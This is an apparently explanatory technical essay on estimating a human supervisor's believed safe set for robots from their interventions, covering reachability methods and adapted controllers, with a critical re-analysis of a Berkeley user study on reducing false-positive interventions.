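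Fitting the line also gives the uncertainty of the result, whereas the Berkeley algorithm returns only the winning candidate. With four points, the 95% confidence interval for the believed braking runs from about 1.5 to 2.9, so we can be fairly sure that this person underestimates the brakes. But the interval for the margin runs from −0.4 to 1.4 metres, so we hardly know whether they want a margin at all. The best estimate of where they would stop a robot travelling at 6 metres per second is 9.5 metres, with an interval from 7.4 to 11.6. The estimated noise is also too low because the sample is so small, and the usual correction raises it from 0.16 to 0.22 metres.

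### Why one speed is not enough

Suppose the supervisor had watched only the faster robots. At 4 metres per second, the candidates subtract 8, 4 and 2 metres from every distance. Subtracting a constant changes the mean of the values but not their spread, so all three candidates have a σ̂ of 0.2 and exactly the same likelihood. Their margins come out as −3.5, 0.5 and 2.5 metres. In fact any believed braking fits equally well if we pair it with the margin

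μ = 4.5 − 8/b

However many interventions we collected at this speed, we could not determine both b and μ. Interventions at 2 metres per second give a second equation, μ = 1.5 − 2/b, and only b = 2 and μ = 0.5 satisfy both.

The Dubins car has only one speed, so engineers need scenes with off-centre as well as head-on approaches, where beliefs and margins have different effects.

Scobee describes a similar difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from what they do. Infinitely many reward functions can make the same behaviour look optimal. McPherson found a related gap when he tested an algorithm that infers forbidden squares on a grid from a hundred simulated trips. The algorithm had trouble with squares away from the direct route, because the trips would rarely have crossed them even if they had been allowed. He suggests filling this gap with new tasks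 that make those squares relevant. For a supervisor's safe set, this means collecting interventions at the speeds, headings and distances at which the robots will work.

Varied data don't help if the library lacks the right explanation. For example, the model doesn't include reaction time. Suppose a supervisor knows the brakes and steps in early only to allow 0.625 seconds for reacting. At speeds of 2, 4 and 6 metres per second, the model's closest fit is a believed braking of 2.5 metres per second squared and a margin of 1.1 metres. This fit predicts where the supervisor will act to within about 0.2 metres, but it describes their beliefs poorly. An employer who took it literally might train them on brakes they already understand.

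### Keeping the estimate conservative

Noisy data can produce an estimated safe set that includes states from which the robot can no longer avoid a crash. McPherson and colleagues guard against this with two priors, which are assumptions about what is plausible, made before looking at the data. Maximising the likelihood together with the priors gives a maximum a posteriori estimate.

The prior on θ assumes that supervisors don't overestimate the robot's agility. It gives equal probability to every candidate whose unsafe region contains the true unsafe region, and zero to all others. Engineers can leave the zero-probability candidates out of the library. For the braking robot, these are the candidates with a believed braking above 4.

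The prior on μ assumes that supervisors intend to act before they think a crash is unavoidable. It gives zero probability to margins at or below zero and treats all positive margins as equally likely. This changes the algorithm only by replacing a negative μ̂ with zero. In the worked example, the change affects the candidate with a braking of 1, whose margin of −2 metres would mean that the supervisor steps in two metres too late by their own reckoning. Measuring the spread of its values around zero instead of −2 raises the spread from 1.51 to 2.5 metres, which makes the candidate an even worse fit.

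The priors can also rule out some of the tied estimates. If the supervisor has only watched robots moving at 4 metres per second, a believed braking below 1.78 would require a negative margin, and one above 4 would mean the supervisor overestimates the brakes. All the values in between still fit equally well.

However, the prior on θ is stricter than the model requires. If the robots are always slow, a supervisor who overestimates the brakes can compensate with a large enough margin, but the prior still rules out that supervisor's actual beliefs. The Berkeley experiment did not use this prior, so an overconfident participant could show up in the data before the researchers excluded them.

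### Ignoring the robots that nobody stopped

The estimator does not use the times when a supervisor watches a robot and leaves it alone, although these also reveal something about the supervisor's safe set. Suppose that, after the interventions at 4 metres per second, the supervisor lets a robot travelling at 2 metres per second come within 2 metres of the wall before it stops on its own. A supervisor who judges the robot's braking correctly and wants 2.5 metres to spare would have stepped in at 3 metres. The robot's uninterrupted approach is therefore good evidence against that candidate. Some other models of intervention do use such evidence.

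The estimator also does not use the moments during an approach when the supervisor looked at the robot and decided to wait. It treats the value at each intervention as one draw from a normal distribution around μ, but in the noisy supervisor model, a person who checks more often steps in earlier.

Suppose two supervisors each have a judgement noise of 1 metre and a robot approaches at 2 metres per second. If one judges it eight times a second, with a fresh error each time, they will step in on average 0.68 metres before it reaches their margin, with a spread of 0.66 metres. If the other judges it only twice a second, they will step in on average 0.27 metres after it passes their margin. The algorithm would therefore report margins almost a metre apart for two people who want the same clearance, and it would underestimate the first supervisor's noise by about a third.

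A fitted margin can still predict when someone will intervene if they keep looking at each robot as often as before. But the Berkeley group recorded its participants' interventions while they watched one car, then had them supervise a whole team. With more robots to watch, a person will look at each one less often, and may step in later than their fitted margin suggests.

The algorithm also assumes that the interventions don't influence each other. This assumption fails if the supervisor is getting tired, learning how the robot moves or recovering from the shock of a crash. If the second intervention at each speed in the worked example just repeated the first, the four interventions would provide about as much information as two. The winning candidate would then be about 23 times as likely as the correct belief, instead of 550 times.

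The algorithm can also select the wrong candidate if the supervisor's behaviour changes during the session. Suppose a supervisor knows exactly how well the robot brakes but grows more relaxed over time. They watch the fast robots first and leave about 2.5 metres to spare, then watch the slow ones and leave about 1 metre. Their average distances would be 4.5 and 1.5 metres, as in the worked example, so the algorithm would select the candidate in which the supervisor believes the brakes are half as strong as they are. Showing fast and slow robots in random order would prevent this mistake.

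### Flat value functions score too well

The likelihood also favours some candidates for a reason unrelated to the supervisor. Under the formula above, the candidate with the smallest variance is selected, even though each candidate's variance is on its own scale. McPherson and colleagues don't discuss this effect when they describe their method.

If the library also contained a copy of one value function with every value multiplied by 0.9 and the margin scaled to match, the copy would describe the same boundary and predict the same interventions as the original. But its values would lie 10% closer together, so after 40 interventions, roughly the number each participant supplied to the Berkeley study, its likelihood would be 68 times the original's.

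Nobody would add such a copy on purpose, but the value functions for different turning rates do differ in steepness. For a car heading for the centre of an obstacle of radius 1, from a distance D, the value is

V = √(D² + R²) − R − 1

where R is the radius of the tightest circle that the supervisor thinks the car can drive. With the true turning rate, R is 3, and at a distance of 4 the value falls by 0.8 for each unit the car travels. If the supervisor thinks the car turns half as sharply, R is 6 and the value falls by only 0.55.

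Suppose the supervisor intervenes at distances of 3.5, 4 and 4.5, always with the car approaching head-on. These data can't distinguish a belief about the turning rate from a margin, so a candidate with the true turning rate and one with half that rate should be about equally likely. Instead, the estimated noise is 0.33 for the first and 0.23 for the second, which makes the second three times as likely. With 40 interventions of the same spread, it would be more than two million times as likely.

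The error comes from comparing probability densities for different quantities. Each candidate gives a density for its own values, but the data are positions. To get a density for positions, we multiply the density at each intervention by the steepness of the value function there, measured along the car's path. With this correction, the two candidates come within 1% of each other. The braking robot needs no correction, because every candidate's value falls by one metre for each metre the robot travels at constant speed.

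In the extreme case, the supervisor thinks the car cannot turn at all and expects every car that approaches head-on to drive through the centre of the obstacle, so the value is −1 at every distance. The variance is then zero and the likelihood infinite, even though this candidate doesn't explain why the person intervened at one place and not another. The prior on μ removes this case by replacing the margin of −1 with zero, but it doesn't remove the milder bias towards slow-turning cars with positive margins.

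The problem is smaller when robots approach from different sides, because the slow-turning candidates are flat only along the direction of travel. The Berkeley data included such approaches, since McPherson shows one participant's interventions spread around the contours of the fitted value function. The algorithm chose a turning rate of 0.75 for that participant, while the true rate was 1. Some of the difference could come from the formula rather than the participant's beliefs.

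The same problem makes the choice of library important. McPherson and colleagues restrict the search to one family of dynamics to make it manageable, but without some restriction the search would also be meaningless. If the algorithm could choose any function, it would choose one with the same value at every intervention.

### Robots with more than three variables

Building a library requires a separate reachability calculation for each candidate. A computer can handle many turning rates for the Dubins car, which has three variables. But with a hundred grid points per variable, a quadrotor drone with 13 variables would need 10²⁶ points for a single candidate. If a supervisor might be wrong about three properties of the robot and engineers try ten values for each, they also need a thousand value functions. McPherson and colleagues therefore limit their claim to systems for which reachability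 analysis is tractable.

Exact methods are still hard to compute for high-dimensional problems. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) widens the range of problems that reachability can address but does not reduce this difficulty.

Researchers have made more progress with approximations. According to *Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems* (2026), DeepReach, which uses a neural network instead of a grid, has worked on systems with up to 10 dimensions. It struggled with docking a spacecraft, where the vehicle must both reach a target and avoid obstacles. The network received almost no training signal over most of the state space, and errors over short time horizons grew over longer ones. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) adds that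 DeepReach needs more data to locate the boundary accurately as systems become more complex.

In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) tested a method on benchmark problems with many more dimensions, up to 80. The method works backwards from the end of the time horizon in short windows, and finishes training the network for one window before starting the next. In many systems, the best avoiding action pushes each control to one of its limits, as full braking and full turning do. The method therefore only has to compare the results of the two limits for each control, and never needs the slope of the value function. In a test with model racing cars, the network took in more than 16,000 numbers describing the view from the car. It avoided collisions on tracks that were not used in training, and on a physical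 radio-controlled car.

Ordinary training penalises errors above and below the true value equally, so a learned value function may overestimate a state's value and classify an unsafe state as safe. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, train the network to err on the low side instead. They prove that the exact solution of their modified problem never exceeds the true value, and lies below it by at most a chosen constant ε times the time horizon. They tested the method on four systems, the largest a 13-dimensional quadrotor, and report fewer unsafe states classified as safe and fewer collisions than with two earlier methods.

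The proof applies to the exact solution, which a trained network only approximates. Givens and colleagues show how to correct for the network's largest error, but engineers can check only finitely many states, so the guarantee is probabilistic.

A constant error in the value function would do little harm when estimating a supervisor's safe set, because it would shift every looked-up value equally and the fitted margin would absorb the shift. Errors that vary from state to state are worse because they add to the estimated noise. A candidate could then rank below another simply because its network was trained less well.

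### Learning the dynamics as well

All the methods above assume that engineers know what counts as a failure and can write down or simulate how the robot moves. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, learn both from data. Their world model is a neural network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how that state will change with each action. They train a classifier to identify which latent states show a failure, then use reinforcement learning to approximate the value function from the world model's predictions.

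In one test, the researchers used a Dubins car, for which a grid calculation correctly identifies the safe states. They trained the world model, which had a latent state of 544 numbers, on 2,000 trajectories of random driving. The learned value function classified states as safe or unsafe with an F1 score of 0.984, where 1 is perfect. A version given the car's true state, dynamics and obstacle scored 0.987. In 250 runs starting from states where the car could still avoid the obstacle, the image-based controller kept it safe in 240 and the controller given the true information did so in 246.

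In another test, a robot arm had to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling any. The method reduced the number of runs with a spill by 63.6% when the arm followed a deliberately poor policy, and it did not require anyone to write equations for how the sweets move inside the bag.

For one version of the car test, Nakamura and colleagues removed every right turn from the training data. The resulting value function classified a state as unsafe if the car could avoid the obstacle only by turning right. The Berkeley model assumes something very similar about people, that they calculate correctly from a mistaken idea of what the robot can do. For robots without known equations, one might therefore build a library by training several world models, each on data that leave out some of the robot's abilities. Nakamura and colleagues did not try to match such models to a person's interventions.

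Some errors in a world model make the estimated safe set too large. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a world model that predicted the robot would jump from a failure region to a safe state when the situation was outside its training data. A value function based on such predictions overestimates how safe the robot is. *When World Models Lie* (2026) also covers safety analysis under wrong predictions. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect solution would be safe only with respect to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. Anyone who builds a library this way would therefore need to check it against the real robot before using it to judge whether a supervisor is conservative.

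A single network may eventually replace the library. *AnySafe* (2025) trains one safety filter for many possible constraints, and a user specifies the constraint with an image while the robot is running. A similar network could take the supervisor's believed dynamics, θ, as an input. Engineers would not have to solve a separate problem for each of a thousand candidates, and they could use the slope of the likelihood with respect to θ to search for the best value directly. They would still have to correct for differences in the steepness of the value functions, because a more flexible search would find the flattest ones more easily than a short list of candidates does.

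## How should robots move once they know the supervisor's safe set?

McPherson and colleagues propose a small change to the minimally invasive controller. The robot still follows its own plan most of the time and still takes the best avoiding action at a boundary, but the boundary is now that of the supervisor's safe set instead of the true one. With the fitted value function V_S in place of V, and an avoidance level α in place of zero, the rule becomes

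g₀(x) if V_S(x) > α, and g*(x) otherwise

where g₀ is the robot's plan and g* the avoiding action. The simplest choice for α is the supervisor's margin, μ.

The supervisor in the earlier example thinks the brakes are half as strong as they are and wants half a metre to spare, and so stops every robot that comes within 4.5 metres of the wall at 4 metres per second. An adapted robot brakes at 4.5 metres if it has detected the wall and carries on at full speed if it hasn't. The supervisor can therefore tell which robots have missed the wall, and has 2.5 metres, or 0.625 seconds, in which to intervene.

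### Why an alarm means a missed obstacle

The Berkeley group proved that the new rule eliminates false positives for an idealised supervisor with no judgement noise. If the robots apply the best avoiding action at the boundary of Ω_S for every obstacle they detect, then any robot the supervisor sees outside Ω_S has not detected the obstacle, so intervening is not a false positive.

To prove this, suppose that a robot outside Ω_S had detected the obstacle. It would have added the obstacle to its keep-out set and computed the same boundary as the supervisor. On reaching that boundary, it would have applied the avoiding action, which keeps V_S from falling further, so it would still be inside Ω_S. This contradicts the assumption that the robot is outside, so it cannot have detected the obstacle, and the supervisor's intervention is not a false positive.

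The supervisor doesn't have to know any of this. They can keep intervening whenever they become worried, and the robots adapt to them.

In the model, the supervisor steps in when V_S reaches μ, which is also when the robot starts to turn or brake. This tie doesn't affect the property, which covers only robots that have left the set. Engineers can avoid the tie by setting α slightly above μ.

The estimate of the supervisor's set doesn't have to be perfect either. If the robots keep to a boundary inside Ω_S, those that have detected an obstacle never reach the supervisor's own boundary. An overcautious estimate therefore still prevents false positives, though it causes some unnecessary detours, whereas an estimate that is too relaxed allows them. In the earlier example with four interventions, the best estimate of where the supervisor would stop a robot travelling at 6 metres per second was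 9.5 metres, but the interval ran up to 11.6 metres. Robots that brake at 9.5 metres could therefore be two metres too late for the supervisor. With so little data, it would be better to choose a boundary from the cautious end of the interval.

### When the robot cannot keep to the set

The proof assumes that the avoiding action keeps V_S from falling. Reachability theory guarantees this for the robot the supervisor imagines, but it may not hold for the real robot, which may have different brakes.

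If the supervisor underrates the robot, this does no harm, because the real robot can do everything the supervisor imagines it can. For the supervisor above, V_S is d − v²/4. When the robot brakes at a rate b, V_S changes at a rate of −v + v·b/2. Braking at 2 metres per second squared holds V_S constant, and full braking at 4 raises it.

Now suppose the supervisor thinks the robot can brake at 6 metres per second squared, so that V_S is d − v²/12. Even when the robot brakes as hard as it can, V_S changes at a rate of −v + 4v/6, or −v/3, so it falls.

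Suppose this supervisor also wants a margin of half a metre, and a robot that has detected the wall approaches at 2 metres per second. It brakes when V_S reaches 0.5, which is 0.83 metres from the wall, and stops 0.33 metres from it, where V_S is 0.33, below the margin. The supervisor sees the robot leave their safe set and intervenes, although the robot had detected the wall and was never in danger. This is a false positive, even though the supervisor has no noise and the robot followed the rule exactly.

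This supervisor can still meet the Berkeley group's assumption that supervisors are conservative. If the robots never exceed 3 metres per second, the supervisor always acts before the point of no return. So the property needs a stronger condition, that the real robot can stay inside Ω_S once it is there. The group's prior on beliefs ensures this by ruling out supervisors who overestimate the robot's agility. But in the experiment the researchers left out that prior and only checked that each fitted set lay inside the true one, which doesn't guarantee that the robot can stay inside the fitted set.

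Engineers can fix the rule by treating everything outside Ω_S as a keep-out set and rerunning the reachability calculation with the robot's real dynamics. In this example, the robot would then brake at its true stopping distance from the wall plus half a metre. At 2 metres per second, that is 1 metre instead of 0.83.

The same difficulty arises when engineers learn a safe set from demonstrations instead of interventions. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove that under ideal conditions one such method recovers the states from which the demonstrator's vehicle could no longer avoid failure, rather than the obstacle itself. They simulated two versions of a car much like the Dubins car, one with strong controls and one with weak controls, and used about 200 demonstrations for training. As the theory predicts, the recovered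 unsafe region was larger for the car with weak controls.

Qadri and colleagues then consider a vehicle that has to respect a set learned from another vehicle. If the original vehicle was less agile, the new one avoids states it could have handled, as a robot does for a supervisor who underrates it. If the original was more agile, the new vehicle may be unable to respect the set. If it can, it has to stay out of an even larger region, like the robot in the last example. A firm that replaces its delivery robots with heavier ones should therefore not reuse the old safe sets, even if the supervisors stay the same.

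The property also depends on whether the robot has detected the obstacle by the time it reaches the supervisor's boundary. At 6 metres per second, the supervisor who underrates the brakes steps in when the robot is 9.5 metres from the wall, though the robot needs only 4.5 metres to stop. A sensor with a range of 6 metres is good enough to prevent a crash, but the robot doesn't detect the wall until it is 3.5 metres past the point where the supervisor steps in.

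### How early should the robot turn?

Real supervisors are noisy, so even with a perfect fit, about half of their interventions come while V_S is still above μ. Robots with α = μ drive freely through those states and keep causing false positives. McPherson and colleagues suggest raising α, and calculate that α = μ + 2σ avoids over 97% of the states in which the supervisor intervened during learning.

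The table applies this to the supervisor who underrates the brakes, assuming their noise is 1 metre and the robot approaches at 4 metres per second.

| Avoidance level α | Share of intervention states avoided | Distance at which the robot brakes (m) | Closest it may come to the wall (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ | 50% | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| μ + σ | 84% | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| μ + 2σ | 97.7% | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| μ + 3σ | 99.9% | 7.5 | 3.5 |

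With each step, the robot brakes another metre earlier, for less benefit than the step before. A more consistent supervisor requires a much smaller margin. With a noise of 0.22 metres, as in the earlier worked example, the robot would brake at μ + 2σ = 4.94 metres instead of 6.5.

A higher α also lets the supervisor see sooner that the robot is safe. McPherson criticises his own rule because the robot waits until the boundary to act, so the supervisor learns only at the last moment that it is safe. In later work, he plans motion that signals the robot's intent sooner. At μ + 2σ, a robot that has detected the wall brakes half a second before it would reach the point where this supervisor usually steps in. In the group's user study, however, the robots used α = μ.

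The 97% figure is a share of past interventions, and doesn't mean that 97% of future approaches will pass without an alarm. The chance of an alarm depends on how long the robot stays near the boundary, because a noisy supervisor may judge it many times. Suppose the supervisor makes eight judgements a second, each with an independent error, and α is μ + 2σ. If the robot brakes at 2 metres per second squared, V_S stays at α for the two seconds it takes to stop. Each judgement has a 2.3% chance of causing an alarm, but the chance over the whole approach is about 31%. If the robot brakes fully, V_S rises quickly and the chance over the approach drops to about 4%.

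It matters which avoiding action the robot takes, as well as when it takes it. Both avoiding actions keep the robot inside the set, and the idealised supervisor would accept either. With a noisy supervisor, the robot should move away from the boundary as fast as it can, even if that means braking harder than the supervisor thought possible. Switching rapidly between the plan and the avoiding action, which Akametalu and colleagues observed, would be a particular problem here because it keeps the robot near the boundary.

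### How much does an alarm tell the supervisor?

With a noisy supervisor, an alarm is only evidence that the robot missed the obstacle. Some illustrative arithmetic shows how strong the evidence is. Suppose robots miss 20% of obstacles, as in the Berkeley team task, and that every robot that misses one causes an alarm. If a share q of the other robots also cause an alarm, the probability that an alarm is warranted is

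0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8q)

If the supervisor becomes alarmed at every robot, q is 1 and the probability is 20%, so the alarm adds nothing to what they already knew. With a single judgement at the boundary, setting α = μ gives a q of 0.5 and a probability of 33%, and setting α = μ + 2σ gives a q of 0.023 and a probability of about 92%. With the repeated judgements described above, a robot that brakes gently at μ + 2σ has a q of 0.31, which lowers the probability to 45%, while one that brakes fully has a q of 0.04 and a probability of 86%.

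Whether the supervisor should act on an alarm also depends on the costs. In the team task, removing an obstacle cost half as many points as a crash. If the supervisor has to decide on the spot, acting pays only when the alarm is more likely than not to be warranted, which requires q to be below 0.25. By this reckoning, a supervisor who cared only about points should ignore the alarms at α = μ and act on them at μ + 2σ, provided that the robots brake hard. (Participants could often do better by waiting to see whether the car turned.)

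Crashes are usually far worse than that. With the earlier penalties of 100 for a crash and 5 for a needless stop, the supervisor should act on any alarm with more than a 5% chance of being warranted, and alarms meet that threshold even when q is 1. Adapting the robots would then not change what the supervisor should do, but it would save the supervisor a lot of work. In 100 approaches, needless stops would fall from 80 to about 2 at a q of 0.023.

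More reliable robots make false alarms harder to tolerate. If the robots miss only 5% of obstacles, and an intervention is again half as bad as a crash, intervening is worthwhile only when q is below about 0.05. At a q of 0.5, fewer than one alarm in ten would be warranted. If a team's sensors improve while its avoidance level stays the same, a shrinking share of its alarms will therefore be warranted.

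### Longer paths and blocked gaps

McPherson and colleagues describe a trade-off between efficiency (short paths) and intelligibility (how easily the supervisor can avoid false positives). How much longer intelligible paths are depends a good deal on where the robots work.

Suppose a robot is 4.5 metres from a loading bay, moving towards it at 4 metres per second, and has to stop half a metre away. An ordinary robot drives on for half a second and then brakes fully for one second. A robot that keeps to this supervisor's set with α = μ has to brake at half that rate all the way, which takes two seconds, half a second longer. If braking this way prevents a needless intervention at half of the stops, it is worth doing whenever an intervention delays the team by more than one second.

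With α = μ + 2σ and a noise of 1 metre, the robot can't reach the bay. When a robot is standing still, V_S is its distance from the wall, so the rule keeps it at least 2.5 metres away however slowly it moves. The allowance made sense at full speed, but it now applies around every obstacle at any speed. Engineers could shrink it as the robot slows down, if the supervisor's judgement is also more precise at low speeds. Smith and Vul found that people's errors grow with the distance they have to predict, which makes that extra precision plausible, but someone would have to check it for robots.

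Extra caution adds little distance for cars steering around obstacles in open space. Between two points 10 units either side of the centre of an obstacle of radius 1, the shortest path round it is 20.1 units long. Doubling the radius lengthens the path by less than 2%, to 20.4 units. But if two such obstacles have their centres 4 units apart, the gap between them is 2 units wide, and doubling both radii closes it. Every robot then has to go round the pair. In a cluttered warehouse, a little extra caution could block most of the useful routes.

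### A personal set or one cautious set for everyone?

Robots can prevent false positives without a personal set for each supervisor by keeping to any boundary that lies inside the safe sets of everyone who might supervise them. The Berkeley group's Conservative set takes this approach. It uses the car's true dynamics but doubles the obstacle's effective size, and it needs no data from the supervisor.

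But the Conservative set puts the caution in the wrong places for some supervisors. A car using this set that drives head-on towards an obstacle of radius 1 turns away 4 units from the obstacle's centre. A supervisor who thinks the car turns half as sharply as it really does would step in at 3.6 units, so the car turns early enough. One who thinks it turns a third as sharply would step in at about 4.4 units, before the car turns. The car also swerves when it would have passed half a unit from the obstacle's edge, although neither supervisor would have minded if they wanted no extra clearance. A fitted set would extend the unsafe region towards the approaching car without widening it at the sides.

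When several people supervise the same fleet, a common safe set also makes all the robots move within the limits of the most cautious supervisor. If three supervisors would stop a robot at 2.5, 3 and 4.5 metres from the wall, the robots have to brake at 4.5 metres whoever is supervising. Personal sets avoid this, but the robots then behave differently after each change of shift, and anyone who stands in for a colleague needs their own set loaded first.

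Scobee argues that robots should do more of the adapting because many of the people they will work with, such as hospital patients and car passengers, have not spent years getting used to a machine, as pilots and surgeons have. But he points out that these users may meet a particular robot only once, too briefly to collect the roughly 40 interventions that the Berkeley group used for each participant. A common set based on other people's data is the realistic option for such users, while a personal set suits someone who supervises the same robots for months.

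The model treats the supervisor's beliefs as fixed, but they may change over months. A supervisor whose robots always brake early never sees how late they could have braked, and so may keep underrating the brakes or come to underrate them more. If the robots also brake gently, the supervisor gets more evidence that the brakes are weak. Braking early and hard would at least show the supervisor what the brakes can do, and engineers could then refit the safe set and let the robots drive a little closer.

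## What happened when the idea was tested on people?

The Berkeley group tested its method in one user study, with 12 people aged 18 to 29 who supervised simulated robots on a screen. Robots that stayed within the participant's safe set caused fewer needless interventions than robots that stayed within the true safe set. But robots that kept the same large distance from every obstacle did at least as well, and they needed no data from the participant.

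### A delivery game with unreliable robots

Each session had three phases. The first was a minute of driving practice. The second was a series of single approaches, and the group used the 440 interventions from this phase to fit each participant's safe set.

The third phase, as McPherson describes it, was a game in which the participant supervised a team of vehicles carrying packages back and forth between depots, with ten randomly placed obstacles in the way. A vehicle had an 80% chance of detecting each obstacle it approached. If it missed one, it crashed unless the participant clicked on the obstacle to remove it. Participants lost as many points for a crash as they earned for a delivery, and half as many for removing an obstacle. Each time they removed one, a new obstacle appeared elsewhere, so they couldn't simply clear the screen.

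This scoring makes guessing a bad strategy. Someone who clicked whenever a vehicle headed for an obstacle would lose half a delivery each time, while someone who never clicked would lose a fifth of a delivery per approach on average.

The researchers compared three safe sets, and all the vehicles in a team used the same one. The Standard set was the true safe set. The Learned set was the participant's own, with the avoidance level α equal to the fitted margin μ. The Conservative set was a generic alternative that doubled the effective size of every obstacle.

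Every participant supervised all three kinds of team, so a person who clicks a lot affected all three averages. The trials came in pairs, each with two different kinds of team, and every participant completed all three possible pairings, for a total of six trials per person and two per safe set. The researchers balanced the order of the sets across trials. They also prepared six obstacle layouts, gave each person a different layout in every trial, and used each layout equally often with each set. Otherwise, practice or an easy layout could have made one set look better than it was.

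The group hypothesized that Learned robots would cause fewer false positives than Standard ones and put less strain on the supervisor, and that trust and team performance would rise as a result. It also hypothesized that people would prefer robots fitted to them over robots that were generally cautious.

### Fewer false positives, by an uncertain amount

The researchers counted an intervention as a false positive if every robot near the removed obstacle had detected it and would have avoided it. This definition is a little lenient, because a participant who misjudges one robot still gets credit for a correct intervention if another robot nearby missed the obstacle. When two robots are near an obstacle, the chance that both have detected it is only 64%.

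| Safe set | Mean false positives per trial | Share of the Standard figure | Share predicted by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.54 | 100% | 100% |
| Learned | 7.31 | 58.3% | 55.4% |
| Conservative | 4.68 | 37.3% | 29% |

An analysis of variance, which compared the averages after allowing for differences between people, found that the choice of safe set had a significant effect on false positives (F(2,20) = 8.72, p < 0.01). The researchers then compared each pair of sets using Tukey's method, which corrects for making several comparisons at once. Both the Learned set (p = 0.0328) and the Conservative set (p < 0.01) caused significantly fewer false positives than the Standard set, but did not differ significantly from each other.

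The analysis included 11 people, although the group recruited 12. The count of 11 comes from the second number in the brackets after F, which is 20. With three sets, that number is two less than twice the number of people.

We can work out how precise the averages are from the published figures. The F value compares the variation between the three averages with the variation left over after allowing for differences between people and sets. For 11 people, the leftover standard deviation is about 4.5 false positives, so two averages must differ by at least about 4.9 to be significantly different under Tukey's method.

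| Comparison | Difference in mean false positives | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard minus Learned | 5.2 | 0.4 to 10.1 |
| Standard minus Conservative | 7.9 | 3.0 to 12.7 |
| Learned minus Conservative | 2.6 | −2.2 to 7.5 |

The Learned set probably reduces false positives, but the reduction could be anywhere from 3% to 80% of the Standard figure. The study could have shown whether the Learned or the Conservative set is better only if the gap between them had been much larger. Learned robots caused 7.31 false positives per trial, so Conservative robots would have had to cause fewer than about 2.5 for the difference to be significant. The result is consistent with the two sets being equally good, and also with the Conservative set being far better.

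Participants lost half a delivery's worth of points for each false positive. Per trial, this came to about 6.3 deliveries' worth with Standard robots, 3.7 with Learned robots and 2.3 with Conservative robots. The overall result also depends on how many deliveries the teams lost to longer paths and crashes. The researchers recorded the number of trips and collisions in each trial but published no results for either.

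The missing collision figures matter most, because a supervisor who stops paying attention has no false positives but lets every robot that fails to detect an obstacle crash. Early turns should make it easier to spot the robots in trouble, so collisions may well have fallen too. But participants who saw most robots turn early might have relaxed and reacted too late to the ones that didn't. We can't tell which happened from the false positives alone.

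### No clear effect on trust or preference

After each pair of teams, participants rated statements about the two teams on a seven-point scale. The statements covered trust, perceived performance, confidence, how easy the robots were to interpret, how fluently the team worked together, and which team the participant preferred.

Trust in the Learned team was not significantly higher than trust in the Standard team (F(1,9) = 1.86, p = 0.21). This test included only ten people, one fewer than the analysis of false positives. If the true effect on trust were as large as the difference in this sample, a study would need more than 40 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The results therefore support the first hypothesis's claim about false positives but leave its claim about trust unresolved.

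The study did not support the second hypothesis, that participants would prefer the Learned team to the Conservative team because its robots took shorter paths. The Learned robots did take shorter arcs around obstacles for 9 of the 11 participants, but preferences between the two teams were indistinguishable from neutral (p = 0.8). The researchers suggest that people cared more about how easily they could avoid false positives than about path length.

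Participants had little reason to care about path length, because a wider berth around a single obstacle adds hardly any distance, and the researchers placed the ten obstacles at random rather than in close groups, where caution would add more. Scobee suggests that a future study should make efficiency more central to the task and use a baseline that is clearly more cautious than the participants' own sets. That would be a fairer test of whether personal sets are worth using, though the more cautious baseline would also be easier to beat.

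### Did the supervisor model predict the result?

The group used the interventions from the second phase to predict how many false positives each set would cause in the third. In the model, false positives can happen only at states inside the robots' safe set. Of the 440 intervention states, 397 lay inside the Standard set and 115 inside the Conservative set, so Conservative robots should cause 29% as many false positives as Standard ones (115/397).

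For the Learned set, the prediction was 220/397, or 55.4%. The 220 is half of 440, the number that the model predicts will fall inside the Learned sets when α equals μ, so it is not a count of interventions.

The observed share of 58.3% is very close to the predicted 55.4%, but it is weak evidence that the model describes the participants' beliefs correctly. Even if the algorithm had picked the wrong turning rate for everybody, it would still have put each margin at the average of that person's interventions, and roughly half of them would still have fallen inside the set. The prediction would also have been the same. The result does support the simpler claim that robots will cause fewer false positives if they turn near the place where someone usually steps in.

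The prediction for the Conservative set is more demanding because it uses an actual count, and it was less accurate. The model predicted about 3.6 false positives per trial, and the participants made 4.68. With so few people, an error of this size could easily be chance. The close match for the Learned set isn't very impressive for the same reason, since any predicted share between about 20% and 97% would have fit the interval in the table above.

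The model also predicted that the Conservative set would beat the Learned one, since it excluded more of the states in which people had intervened. That prediction follows from the choice of α = μ. At the buffered level of μ + 2σ, only about 10 of the 440 states would remain, and the same calculation predicts 0.3 false positives per trial, far fewer than for the Conservative set. Running the robots at that level would have tested the model much harder and given the personal sets a real chance of performing best.

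Participants also had different tasks in the two phases. In the second, they steered a car away from an obstacle and lost no points for swerving early. In the third, they had a whole team of robots to watch and lost points each time they clicked on an obstacle. Losing points and having to divide their attention should both make people wait longer. If so, the boundary that the researchers fitted in the second phase may have been further from the obstacles than the one people used in the third, and the Learned robots would have been more cautious than they needed to be.

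Removing an obstacle also saves a robot that can no longer turn away in time. If a Standard car fails to detect the obstacle of radius 1, it is 1.65 units from the edge when it passes the point where it should have turned, and the participant can click until it reaches the edge. Under the Conservative set the distance is 3 units, which gives the participant nearly twice as long to notice that the car hasn't turned. Under the Learned set it is 2.6 units for someone who thinks the car turns half as sharply as it does and wants no extra clearance.

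This suggests another explanation for the results. Participants may have learned where the cars in each team usually turned, and clicked if one went past that point. Earlier turns would then help because they leave more time to react, whether or not they match the person's beliefs about the car. The order of the three averages fits this explanation and the supervisor model equally well. The researchers could have distinguished the two explanations by having some participants supervise robots fitted to someone else. If matching matters, those robots should cause more false positives than robots that turn equally early but follow the participant's own set.

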